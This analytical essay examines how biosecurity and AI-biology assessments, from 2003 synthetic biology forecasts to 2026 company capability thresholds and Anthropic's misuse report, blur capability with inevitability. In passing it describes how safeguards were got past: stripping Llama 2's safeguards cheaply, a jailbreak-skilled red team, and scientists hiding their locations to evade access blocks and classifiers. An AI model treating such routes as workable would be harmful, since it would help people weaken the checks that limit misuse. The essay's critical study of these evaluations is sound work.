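| Who | Where and when | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rob Carlson, a leading promoter of synthetic biology | Biosecurity journal, 2003 | "the proliferation of skills and materials is inevitable" |
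| Michele Garfinkel and colleagues | Report for the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organisation, 2007 | In ten years "it may be easier to synthesize" almost any dangerous virus than to get it in other ways |
| A US commission on weapons of mass destruction | Report, 2008 | "Unless the world community acts decisively", terrorists will more likely than not use such a weapon by the end of 2013 |
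| Mukunda and colleagues | Academic journal, 2009 | Synthetic biology includes a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge" |
| Tara O'Toole, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security | Senate testimony, 2011 | Procedures for altering and making viruses "will inexorably become simpler and more available" |
| Adam Bernier and Patrick Rose | Security website, 2014 | The chances of more attacks "will inevitably increase" |

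Carlson's "inevitable" and O'Toole's "inexorably" both mean that the technology's spread is unstoppable, so they are determinist about its arrival. Jefferson and colleagues give a good reason to doubt such language, since the evidence they cite indicates that progress depends on investment. The price of DNA synthesis had fallen for years but more or less stopped falling in 2008, and by 2014 several specialists, including Carlson, were discussing whether there was enough investment to bring further advances.

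Carlson and O'Toole were determinists about how the technology would develop but not about what it would do to society, since neither claimed that attacks had to follow. Carlson's article was about how to combat misuse. O'Toole had led the design of two exercises in which participants rehearsed their response to a smallpox outbreak, which would have been pointless if the response couldn't make any difference.

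Garfinkel and colleagues were more careful. They said that making even a simple virus was still relatively difficult, and they hedged their forecast with "may". The forecast also compares two routes, either of which could be hard. But between those two statements they wrote that the risk of misuse "will rise" as the technology became faster and more accessible, which on its own is an unspecified claim. The report as a whole is conditional, because most of it sets out options for governing access to synthetic DNA. Gerald Epstein, who co-wrote it, later presented the "biotech revolution" model at the workshop Vogel described in 2013. Since he had helped to write a conditional forecast, Vogel's model describes a tendency better than it describes particular people's beliefs.

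The sentence from Mukunda and colleagues sounds the most aggressive of the six, but it is also conditional, because it describes the goal of a programme that could lose its funders or fail. Mukunda and colleagues called tacit knowledge "one of the most important current barriers" to producing biological weapons, which implies that there are others. They did not discuss motive in that passage, and they did not need to in order to make a claim about a barrier. Elsewhere in the article, they examined how synthetic biology might strengthen defences, for example by speeding up vaccine development.

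Marris and colleagues nevertheless treat the passage as part of an argument that synthetic biology *will* eventually eliminate the need for tacit knowledge. In the words they quote, a research centre only "seeks to eliminate" it, and might fail. Two of the passage's three authors worked for that centre, so they may well have expected it to succeed. Even so, they agreed with their critics that tacit knowledge was a major obstacle to making weapons, and disagreed at most about how long it would remain one.

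Nobody was testing AI models on biology in 2003, so the question about test scores needs adapting. The nearest equivalent is whether a statement treats what one laboratory has done as something that people in general can do. China's delegation to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, made that mistake in 2011 when it asserted that some individuals could now make deadly viruses. Well-resourced professional laboratories had done the experiments behind such fears. The assertion exaggerated what people could do, but it was not a claim that technology dictates what they will do.

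Bernier and Rose came closest to full determinism. They applied "inevitably" to the chances of attack, which rules out the possibility that better policing or public health could offset the technology, although even they wrote that the threat "may be changing". The commission's warning was far more frightening and gave a date, but the word "unless" made it conditional. However, "acts decisively" was so vague that nobody could say in advance which policies would satisfy the condition.

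### The belief that both camps shared

Synthetic biologists hoped for deskilling and security officials feared it, but both groups talked as if it were coming. Marris and colleagues call the resulting difficulty the "synthetic biology/engineering conundrum". If engineering does away with the need for tacit knowledge, the benefits and the dangers both grow. If tacit knowledge remains important, outsiders will struggle to use the field's methods, so there is less to fear, but the field is also less revolutionary than its founders claimed.

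Some of the field's founders publicised its dangers themselves. Drew Endy, one of the most prominent, wrote in a 2003 report meant to attract government funding that the technology's development "appears inevitable", and its distribution "uncontrollable". Marris and colleagues suggest that such talk advertised the field's power and made its leaders look responsible. Security organisations existed to manage threats, and a senior health official at the Department of Homeland Security joked that they were "paid to be paranoid". Both groups therefore had reasons to overlook what STS scholars knew about skill. Marris and colleagues borrow the term "uncomfortable knowledge" for what institutions ignore because acknowledging it would interfere with their goals.

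They support this with a search of six influential reports on synthetic biology and biosecurity, none of which contained the term "tacit knowledge". This is weak evidence that the reports overlooked the idea, since one of them, the Venter Institute report, said plainly that making viruses was difficult. A comparison of two articles by the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker is more persuasive. His 2006 article, which didn't mention tacit knowledge, had 96 citations by 2014, while his 2011 article, which discussed it in depth, had five. The earlier article had been in print longer, but it still received about seven times as many citations per year.

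Showing that a belief is convenient doesn't show that it is false. Jefferson and colleagues admit that the same suspicion applies to STS scholars, who have an interest in stressing complexity because it creates demand for their expertise.

The meaning of deskilling shifted during the workshop. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes and has since extended her argument to AI, described the failures of the Soviet programme. A synthetic biologist replied that "lots of these things will go away because this is engineering", which alarmed the security experts. Some of the synthetic biologists then explained that deskilling meant only making the work more systematic. One pointed out that aeroplanes consist of well-understood parts, but few ordinary people could build and fly one.

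That is a reasonable position, but it differs from the claim that had alarmed the security experts. In the aeroplane sense, standard parts could greatly help an organisation with money and trained staff while doing little for an amateur at home. Endy, who was not at the workshop, held to the stronger version. When Marris said on Twitter that no iGEM team could rebuild a dangerous virus even if the competition's rules allowed it, Endy called that wishful thinking. But he also objected to confusing a pathogen with a weapon, a distinction Jefferson and colleagues had also drawn. He and Marris disagreed about what students could do in a laboratory, and neither claimed that an attack was inevitable.

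Marris and colleagues thought the worst result of the shared belief was that policy concentrated on amateurs and outsiders. The only measure even partly in place was the screening of orders and customers by DNA suppliers. Customer checks mostly confirmed that an order came from a legitimate organisation. But investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to Bruce Ivins, a professional biologist who worked for the US Department of Defense.

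## Academic and official assessments of AI and biology since 2023

In 2023 the worry about deskilling moved from DNA synthesis to chatbots. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist affiliated with a foundation that works on screening DNA orders, was the senior author of two early studies. Both concluded that language models "will" put dangerous abilities within many people's reach. Most later assessments use "may" and "could", though some make stronger claims in their summaries than in their main text.

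### A classroom and a hackathon

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), by Soice, Rocha and colleagues, describes an exercise in an MIT course in which people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. They worked in three groups of three or four, using GPT-4 and several weaker systems. The chatbots named four viruses, outlined how scientists obtain them and pointed to published instructions. Soice and colleagues concluded from this that, once scientists have credibly identified such viruses, language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible", and that untrained people would be among those who gain access.

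The claim by Soice and colleagues depends on scientists first identifying a virus that could credibly start a pandemic, and they explained that none of the four viruses was especially likely to do so. They also acknowledged that chatbots "cannot yet" guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. But they attributed this mainly to how few suitable viruses are publicly known, and thought it virtually certain that scientists would find new ways to engineer them.

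They also did not think wide access was inevitable. Right after the sentence with "will", they recommended testing models independently before release, removing some scientific papers from training data, and screening all synthetic DNA.

There is much less evidence for the step from the chatbots' answers to wide access. Nobody did any laboratory work. The groups ran out of time before they could ask a chatbot to guide them through the published instructions, and Soice and colleagues thought there was little need because those instructions were so detailed. Vogel's interviews with the poliovirus team give a reason to doubt that such detail is enough. No group worked with a search engine alone, so the exercise couldn't measure uplift. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that it was a classroom exercise and not a rigorous experiment, but the answer to the question about test scores is still "yes",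 because their conclusion assumes that untrained people could carry out what a chatbot wrote.

Four months later, members of the same group studied open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model privately and alter it. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, gave 17 people one to three hours with two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. One version still had its safeguards. Other developers had removed them from the second for about $200, whereas training the original cost an estimated $5 million. Participants had to state their pretended malicious aims openly, because the researchers wanted to imitate future models that refuse every obviously dangerous request. The safeguarded version almost always refused,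 and the altered one almost always tried to help.

No participant obtained all the information they needed, although one came close. In the abstract, Gopal and colleagues nevertheless concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models, however well safeguarded, "will trigger the proliferation of capabilities sufficient to acquire pandemic agents". In the body of the paper, they wrote that several participants had found the task would be feasible "for someone with suitable wet lab skills". The abstract omits this condition about wet lab skills, which are the subject of the deskilling argument.

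The claim also depends on a company deciding to publish, and Gopal and colleagues proposed liability laws to discourage companies from doing so. They therefore thought people could stop these abilities from spreading before a release but could do little to stop them afterwards, which is a clear example of the lock-in that Héder described.

The hackathon measured how much difference safeguards make, because participants compared two versions of one model. It couldn't measure uplift, since nobody tried the same task with only a search engine. Gopal and colleagues also wrote that their findings "demonstrate" what releasing future models would do. One hackathon that tested a single model can't demonstrate that. Their conclusion was a reasonable forecast, based on the assumption that models would go on improving.

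### Who gains from which tool

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, introduced the term "biological design tool" and distinguished the users these tools would help from those chatbots would help. He argued that chatbots may lower barriers for people with little expertise, while design tools "will expand the capabilities of sophisticated actors". The "will" refers only to what skilled groups will be able to do with better tools, and they would still need a reason to do harm.

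Sandbrink's diagram of these effects includes the condition "if no safeguards are deployed". The abstract omits that phrase but recommends several safeguards, so readers can still tell that the outcome is open. Sandbrink also wrote that a chatbot might have corrected a basic misunderstanding by Aum Shinrikyo's chief scientist, but that the cult's biological weapons programme failed for other reasons as well.

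Sandbrink thought terrorist attacks with specially designed pathogens were improbable, partly because very few people want to carry them out. But an AI assistant that makes laboratory work look easier might persuade more people to try, an effect Righetti later quantified. Judged by the four questions, Sandbrink's assessment is conditional, and it is the most complete of the three from 2023.

Sandbrink's paper is cautious, but hardly any evidence could refute a claim that something "may" happen. Sandbrink described the risks as still largely speculative and asked for studies comparing people who use a language model with people who use only the internet.

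### A controlled test, and the rest of the chain

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, made that comparison in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). They asked twelve teams of three to play attackers in one of four scenarios, each with a goal and a set of resources. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Eight experts in biology or security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

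The overall score combined two ratings:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

Multiplying the ratings, as in the product model of risk, means that a good score on one can't fully make up for a bad score on the other. One team got 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, so its plan scored 2.37, while a simple average would have given it 2.88.

Teams with a language model averaged 3.30, slightly below the 3.52 average for teams without one. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 64% of the time. No plan reached the range that the experts considered satisfactory.

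Twelve teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Differences between teams mattered more than access to a model. An extra team of people skilled at getting round models' safeguards produced the highest-scoring plan, at 5.24, but judging by its chat logs, this was mainly because its members read scientific papers diligently. The experts also did not formally discuss this plan, a step that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. One of the four internet-only teams spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and scored lowest among them.

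Mouton and colleagues concluded that the two models could not usefully help someone plan a biological attack. They also reported that one model refused to answer many detailed questions, which is a reason to doubt the conclusion for that model. The refusals are evidence that a safeguard worked, but they do not show what the model could have told someone who got past it.

Reassuring claims can also be stated without their conditions. Mouton and colleagues tested planning but not laboratory work, which they expected to be even harder. Yet RAND wrote in the abstract that using the models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". The study measured the quality of plans, and a plan's score, high or low, doesn't show how likely an attack is or how much the models changed that risk.

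In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Aidan Peppin and colleagues drew attention to the stages that such tests leave out. They treated access to information as one link in a chain from a malicious intention to an idea, then to biological data, a living agent, testing and release. A chatbot might improve access to information without making an attack likely, because the later steps need equipment, materials and training. They knew of no experiment that had measured how help with information affects those later steps. The laboratory trial reported in 2026 has since measured this effect for some of those steps.

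The argument about the chain is sound, but Peppin and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion than their evidence allowed. They found the existing studies immature and often speculative, yet took them to suggest that current models "do not pose an immediate risk". Studies that are too weak to establish a danger cannot rule one out either. Several members of the team worked for companies that develop language models, but that does not weaken the argument about the chain.

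They also made an opposing paper, by Soice and colleagues, sound more determinist. When they quoted its conclusion about wide access, they replaced the words "as soon as they are credibly identified" with an ellipsis, which removed the condition. They may only have wanted to save space.

Two papers framed the same estimate differently. Gopal and colleagues wrote that "as many as 30,000" researchers might have the laboratory skills to assemble one kind of virus, while Peppin and colleagues wrote that the necessary skills and materials were limited to "only 30,000 people globally". Whether the figure is alarming depends on how many of those people would ever want to cause harm, which neither group estimated.

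Developers have long since surpassed the models behind these findings. Mouton and colleagues used models available in summer 2023, and the newest chatbot in the experiments that Peppin and colleagues reviewed was Claude 3, from early 2024. Neither result shows how much a current model would help, although the argument about the chain doesn't depend on a model's age.

Some RAND researchers have since challenged the assumption that tacit knowledge would hold attackers back, in a 2025 paper. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), also at RAND, tested seven AI agents, systems that use software to carry out tasks in several steps, in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* The agents could begin to operate biological design tools, as Sandbrink had suggested language models might. Lee and colleagues wrote that this "could lower expertise barriers for actors" who want to use such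 tools. Their claim is conditional and goes little further than the test, which measured what the agents did, not what people achieved with them.

### Official and policy assessments from 2025 and 2026

Governments and policy institutes now draw on a much larger literature. An expert committee convened by the US National Academies wrote *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 50 experts in June 2025. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes American policy as of August 2026.

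| Assessment | A key claim | Conditions stated |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies | The risk "materializes in the physical world only when biological agents are produced" | Suitable data to train models; physical production; someone with the intent, skill and resources; a usable weapon; limits on what defences can do |
| Federation of American Scientists | General-purpose models "may be lowering barriers to bio-relevant knowledge, planning, and troubleshooting" | Equipment, materials and tacit knowledge; gaps in several layers of defence |
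| Belfer Center | AI tools can help users "substitute for previously tacit knowledge acquired with decades of experience" | Laboratories, trained staff, equipment and testing; DNA suppliers that fail to screen orders |

The National Academies committee studied biological design tools but not general chatbots. It recommended an "if-then" strategy for the US government. If a certain kind of data becomes available, agencies should check whether models trained on it have gained a certain ability and, if so, assess the risk and act to reduce it. Some AI companies use thresholds for their own models in a similar way.

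The claim "If AI becomes good enough, attacks will follow" is determinist despite the "if", because technology is the only condition. In the committee's version, the part after "then" is a decision by an agency, so the strategy assumes that people can still prevent harm.

The committee also referred readers to a 2018 framework with four factors: how usable the technology is, how usable it would be as a weapon, what attackers would need, and what others could do to limit the harm. Using it requires considering motive and defences. The committee itself assessed only capability, and it stated that a formal risk assessment would also have to include intent. This is why it wrote in the summary that it was important to distinguish capability from intent, but wrote in the chapter on design that "intent cannot be separated from capability" when assessing risk.

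In the summary, the committee wrote that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. It repeated this claim in the chapter, but its formal conclusion there was narrower: nobody could use such tools to design and then build agents able to cause an epidemic or pandemic. According to the Belfer Center, scientists in 2025 used computers to design the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, and the resulting viruses worked. That result at least casts doubt on the broader claim but doesn't affect the narrower one.

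The National Academies committee was more cautious about physical production in its summary than in the chapter. In the chapter, it wrote that the capabilities of AI biological models do not affect this bottleneck. In the summary, it wrote that AI tools "do not necessarily reduce" the obstacles, and that automated laboratories might reduce them in future. The chapter's claim is too strong because, as the committee itself pointed out, a tool that produces better designs leaves fewer to make and test. Somebody still has to make and test those designs, however, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* also makes this weaker point. Even the press release, Fuller's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (2025), states only that the tools "could also be misused".

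The Federation of American Scientists made the same claim with three different degrees of certainty. The heading of its first finding states without qualification that AI is "lowering barriers and raising the ceiling". The executive summary says chatbots "can" do this for a wider range of users. The text below the heading says they "may be" doing it, then explicitly rejects the determinist reading by adding that this "does not automatically translate into real-world harm".

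The executive summary leaves out that rejection but keeps most of the conditions. It mentions tacit knowledge, the difficulty of measuring uplift, and defences ranging from model safeguards to outbreak preparations, so the omission is less serious than it would be in a summary that gave only the danger. In the body, the Federation also warned policymakers against being overconfident that a model's impressive answers amount to real ability or that today's obstacles will last.

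The document is a record of a meeting, and it reports what "several" or "many" participants thought without giving numbers, which limits its value as evidence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, co-hosted and funded the event, so the guests may have been more worried than experts in general. One participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022.

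The Belfer Center's summary omits a more important qualification. In the summary, the Center wrote that AI tools can help people "substitute for" tacit knowledge that once took decades to acquire, but only the body adds that this "would not immediately replace hands-on expertise entirely". Without that sentence, a claim that AI can partly replace expertise reads like a claim that it can replace it completely. The summary does list laboratories and trained staff among the physical obstacles that "still matter", so an attentive reader could infer that some skill is still needed.

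The Center's main evidence on skill is that leading models outperform experts on tests of virology knowledge. It then wrote, with a fair hedge, that a non-expert "could theoretically" use an unrestricted model for help across a complex piece of technical work. In a later passage on the causes of rising risk, it wrote without the hedge that "non-state actors will gain unprecedented biomanufacturing know-how". The Center thus moved from models' test scores to a prediction about what people will be able to do, although the laboratory trial found no significant advantage for novices. Later models may well help more, but a virology test can't establish that.

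The Center makes the same shift from "may" to "will" in a single sentence. It says that AI may reduce the need for some laboratory resources, then adds that governance cannot wait "until these material constraints are made obsolete". The word "until" implies that the constraints will become obsolete and that only the date is uncertain.

Like Carlson's and O'Toole's statements in the synthetic biology debate, these lines are determinist about the technology but not about attacks. The Center's recommendations are not determinist. It proposes licensed auditors for AI models, screening of all but the shortest DNA orders, and better detection of outbreaks. The assessment as a whole is conditional, though it contains determinist sentences.

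The Center rated the likelihood of an AI-enabled biological threat in the next two years as medium (10% to 40%), and that of a natural epidemic or pandemic like COVID-19 in 2026 as low (at most 10%). Even allowing for the different periods, it would be surprising if AI-enabled events were more likely than natural ones, and the Center gave no calculation to support this. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate can't be compared directly with the Center's, because the Center's "medium" impact could include much smaller events and it never defined exactly what would count as an AI-enabled biological event.

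For the period beyond two years, the Center rated the risk 4 out of 5 without new safeguards and 3 out of 5 with them. The whole difference comes from a lower impact rating, while the likelihood stays at medium. This is odd, because tighter control of biological materials is supposed to stop people from making a weapon, which should lower the likelihood. Perhaps it does, but the rating bands are too wide to show the change.

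### The missing estimate of motive

All these assessments describe or assume a malicious person, but none estimates how many such people there are. Gopal and colleagues told their participants to pretend to be malicious, the RAND scenarios specified the attacker's goal, and the National Academies committee set intent aside. The Belfer Center assumed the motive too, opening with an imagined attack by someone with minimal training and "only determination and technology".

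This is legitimate for a claim about a barrier, but it means none of these tests can support a forecast of attacks, whatever their results.

Past attacks help only a little in forecasting. Mouton and colleagues cited a terrorism database in which 36 of 209,706 attacks over 50 years, about 0.02%, used a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. Jefferson and colleagues had accepted only three confirmed attempts, so the count depends heavily on the definition. Such attacks are rare on any count, and a forecast depends on why they are rare. A model that supplied the necessary skill could lead to many more attacks if people have wanted to carry them out but lacked that skill, and would change much less if hardly anyone has wanted to.

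## AI companies' thresholds for biological capability

AI companies have to decide what to do with each new model without a good estimate of how many people want to cause an epidemic. The leading developers base that decision partly on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls these "if-then" commitments and uses biology as its example: if a model could help someone create dangerous weapons, then the company should guard it more strictly against misuse and theft. The National Academies committee recommended the same form of rule to the US government.

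### How a threshold works

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" biological level when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The framework counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, which is more training than the participants in the MIT classroom exercise had. "Counterfactual" makes this a threshold for uplift, but OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

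If a rival's free chatbot already gives novices most of the help they need, a new model that adds nothing to it could still count as High, because the comparison is with 2021, when novices had neither. This stops a developer from excusing every model as only slightly better than the last one. It also means that a High rating doesn't measure how much a model's release adds to the danger.

Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. *CB Threat Models*, a reader's notes on Anthropic's policy, gives the wording of CB-1. The current version of CB-2 dates from May 2026, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* compares it with the old one.

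| Threshold | Who would use the model | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Enable them to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significantly help them to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon, and to deploy it |
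| OpenAI's Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Enable the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without human intervention |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Developers of a new weapon | Stand in for world-leading specialists from start to finish |

CB-1 covers deploying a weapon, whereas the High threshold covers only creating a threat. A model could in principle reach one without the other because, as Endy and Jefferson both insisted, a pathogen is not the same as a weapon.

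To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests with preset pass marks. It can then commission slower studies, such as laboratory work or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, which avoids the problem RAND had when one of its models declined to answer. A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the results and makes a recommendation to the company's top leadership. A High rating is therefore a human judgement. Outsiders have trouble checking it because, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, the framework doesn't describe the tests in detail.

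Anthropic runs separate automated tests for its two thresholds. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the tests for CB-2 were computer-based prediction and design tasks.

If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must protect its weights from theft, and it must add safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. These safeguards can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users, and giving access only to people the company trusts. At the Critical level, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough.

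### The "cannot rule out" rule

Companies have often applied these safeguards without concluding that a model had crossed the threshold. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic measured how much the model helped people plan to acquire a weapon, had experts try to misuse it, and tested it on virology tasks. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous uplift, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic later called this "a precautionary decision".

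OpenAI did much the same two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer for its user. It treated the system as High in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that in June OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had said he expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High. The rule also applies outside biology. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

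The rule reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring a company to show that a model is safe before omitting the safeguards. An example with invented numbers shows why this can be sensible. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that a model would give novices real help. If it would, releasing it without safeguards would cause an expected $1 billion of harm, after allowing for the strong likelihood that nobody attacks. The overall expected harm without safeguards is therefore $100 million. Safeguards that prevented this harm would cost $20 million, so they are worth paying for even though the company is 90% sure that the model gives no such help, and surer still that there will be no attack.

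A company that says "We cannot rule it out" is therefore describing its evidence, not predicting what attackers will do. Outsiders can't tell from the statement alone whether the model is dangerous or the tests were poor, and a company that ran no tests would have to say the same thing. People who cite the statement as proof that AI has made biological attacks more likely misread it.

By 2026 Anthropic was making firmer claims about novices. It judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, and the open question became how much its models could help experts. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models, including Opus 4, had been well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer give that assurance about its current models. The statement about Opus 4 doesn't contradict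 the company's caution over that model, which was about novices and known weapons.

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Both statements can be true, because a model may speed up a good team without replacing the world's best specialists. But Anthropic had changed the definition of CB-2 only two weeks earlier. According to ConductAtlas, the old version focused on help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts, and Anthropic called the new one a clarification. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the update "revises" the threshold to match more closely the danger it has in mind. The old wording sounds much closer to what Anthropic said Mythos 5 could do. A critic may reasonably suspect that the company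 moved the threshold, though the new wording does identify a more distinct danger, since any good scientific tool gives experts some help.

### Whether the thresholds are determinist

A company whose threshold commits it to holding a model back until it has good enough safeguards must believe that its own decisions affect what happens, so it doesn't treat the technology's spread as unstoppable. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model released in two forms. The form for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology. Both forms have the same underlying ability, so the difference in what users can do comes from a decision about access.

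OpenAI makes one concession to the idea that technology spreads regardless. If another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other company. In Bimber's terms this is a normative account, in which competition between companies is the driving force. The conditions limit how far OpenAI can use its rivals as an excuse, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

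Test scores are limited evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, because the thresholds are defined by what people could do with a model and the tests mostly measure what the model can do. OpenAI acknowledges this by calling its automated tests proxies. Inferring one from the other is harder to defend when a company moves from saying it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold to saying the model has "probably crossed" it. *CB Threat Models* cites the substantial time that Mythos Preview saves even experts as one reason to think it had crossed CB-1. That is uplift, but CB-1 concerns people with only basic training, and older models did not significantly help novices in the laboratory trial. Mythos Preview may help them more, but the time it saves experts doesn't show whether a novice would succeed.

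The definitions don't cover motive. OpenAI associates a High model with a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks by non-state groups. Like the academic assessments, it doesn't estimate how many people want to carry out such attacks but lack the skill. The missing estimate is acceptable in a rule for deciding when to add safeguards, because a few such people would be enough to justify them.

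In their thresholds, Anthropic and OpenAI describe their own defences in detail but hardly describe anyone else's. Elsewhere, Anthropic (2026) has called on governments to invest in making a biological attack harder to carry out, and OpenAI has written that societies need to strengthen their resilience faster than AI increases the risk. The thresholds are conditional claims that rely on a weak link between test scores and human ability.

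The companies' thresholds also cover only part of the technology. A researcher who designs biological systems with AI argued in War on the Rocks that the most important tools for designing viruses are specialised ones, built with a fraction of the resources that chatbots need. Stricter rules for chatbots would do little to limit these specialised tools.

### Five cases from Anthropic's users

Tests can't show whether anyone would misuse a model. Anthropic tried to provide evidence on this question in its September 2026 misuse report, which described five cases in which people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It withheld the names of the institutions and countries. The users were working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, and they hid their locations to gain access.

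Two of the cases involved research that could make a virus more dangerous. In one, Anthropic's classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous content, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists and banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. In the other, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers protected the stronger ones, and Anthropic judged the help these models gave to be mainly clerical.

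In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a full grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The other two scientists used computers to study or redesign venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. Their work went ahead almost unhindered. Anthropic did ban their accounts, but the reason it gave was that they had evaded its regional restrictions.

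All of these people were professionals, so the cases provide almost no evidence about novices, whom High and CB-1 are meant to cover. They are more relevant to the question behind CB-2, how much AI speeds up people who are already skilled. The cases also don't show how common such work is, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

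Anthropic wrote that it did not assert that the scientists intended harm, and that the cases were evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats" but of state-linked research with both peaceful and harmful uses. Some of the press dropped these qualifications. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", and Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* described the five cases in almost the same words. Both presented as fact what Anthropic had said the research "could support". The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) kept the qualifier "possible" in its headline.

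Anthropic bears some of the blame. The report also covers cybercrime and fraud, and Anthropic opened it by announcing that it had disrupted "threat actors" who tried to use Claude for "malicious activity", and listed biological misuse among the areas covered. A journalist who read only the introduction would have had good reason to think the five scientists were malicious. As in several of the academic assessments, the opening claims more than the body supports.

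### What a request reveals about intent

A request to a chatbot shows what subject someone is working on and roughly how much they know. A series of requests can also show what they do after a refusal. Requests don't show who is paying for the work or why, or whether anyone has carried it out.

Even perfect knowledge of the sender's intentions might not be enough to tell whether a request would help a weapons programme, because an honest scientist may be working for one without knowing it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An explicit request for a weapon is also ambiguous, since the sender may be a terrorist, a teenager or a journalist testing the safeguards.

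Outside experts drew different conclusions from the five cases. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky virus research, collected many of their comments from the press. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological defence at George Mason University, said it was impossible to determine "what, if any, relationship this research had" to a state weapons programme. He would want to know about the researchers' publications, their institution and its funding, and any other evidence that the country had an active programme. The virologist Kristian Andersen thought the work was just basic research.

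Wain-Hobson objected that nobody quoted had mentioned how the scientists hid their identities and bypassed Anthropic's controls, which he thought conscientious researchers would hardly do. But Anthropic blocks whole countries, so scientists there must conceal their location to use Claude at all. If 95% of harmless users in a blocked country hide their location, and 99% of malicious ones do, then learning that someone has hidden theirs raises the odds of malice by only about 4%. Those figures are invented, but the true ones are probably close together too. One scientist's request that Claude keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in official progress reports is harder to dismiss. It suggests a wish for secrecy, though the reason is unknown.

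Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told The New York Times that Russia, China and North Korea have biological weapons programmes, and that it was therefore imperative to deny their researchers access to such models. His argument rests on the existence of those programmes, not on the five cases. If he is right about them, it may make sense to refuse access even to a scientist whose own intentions are harmless.

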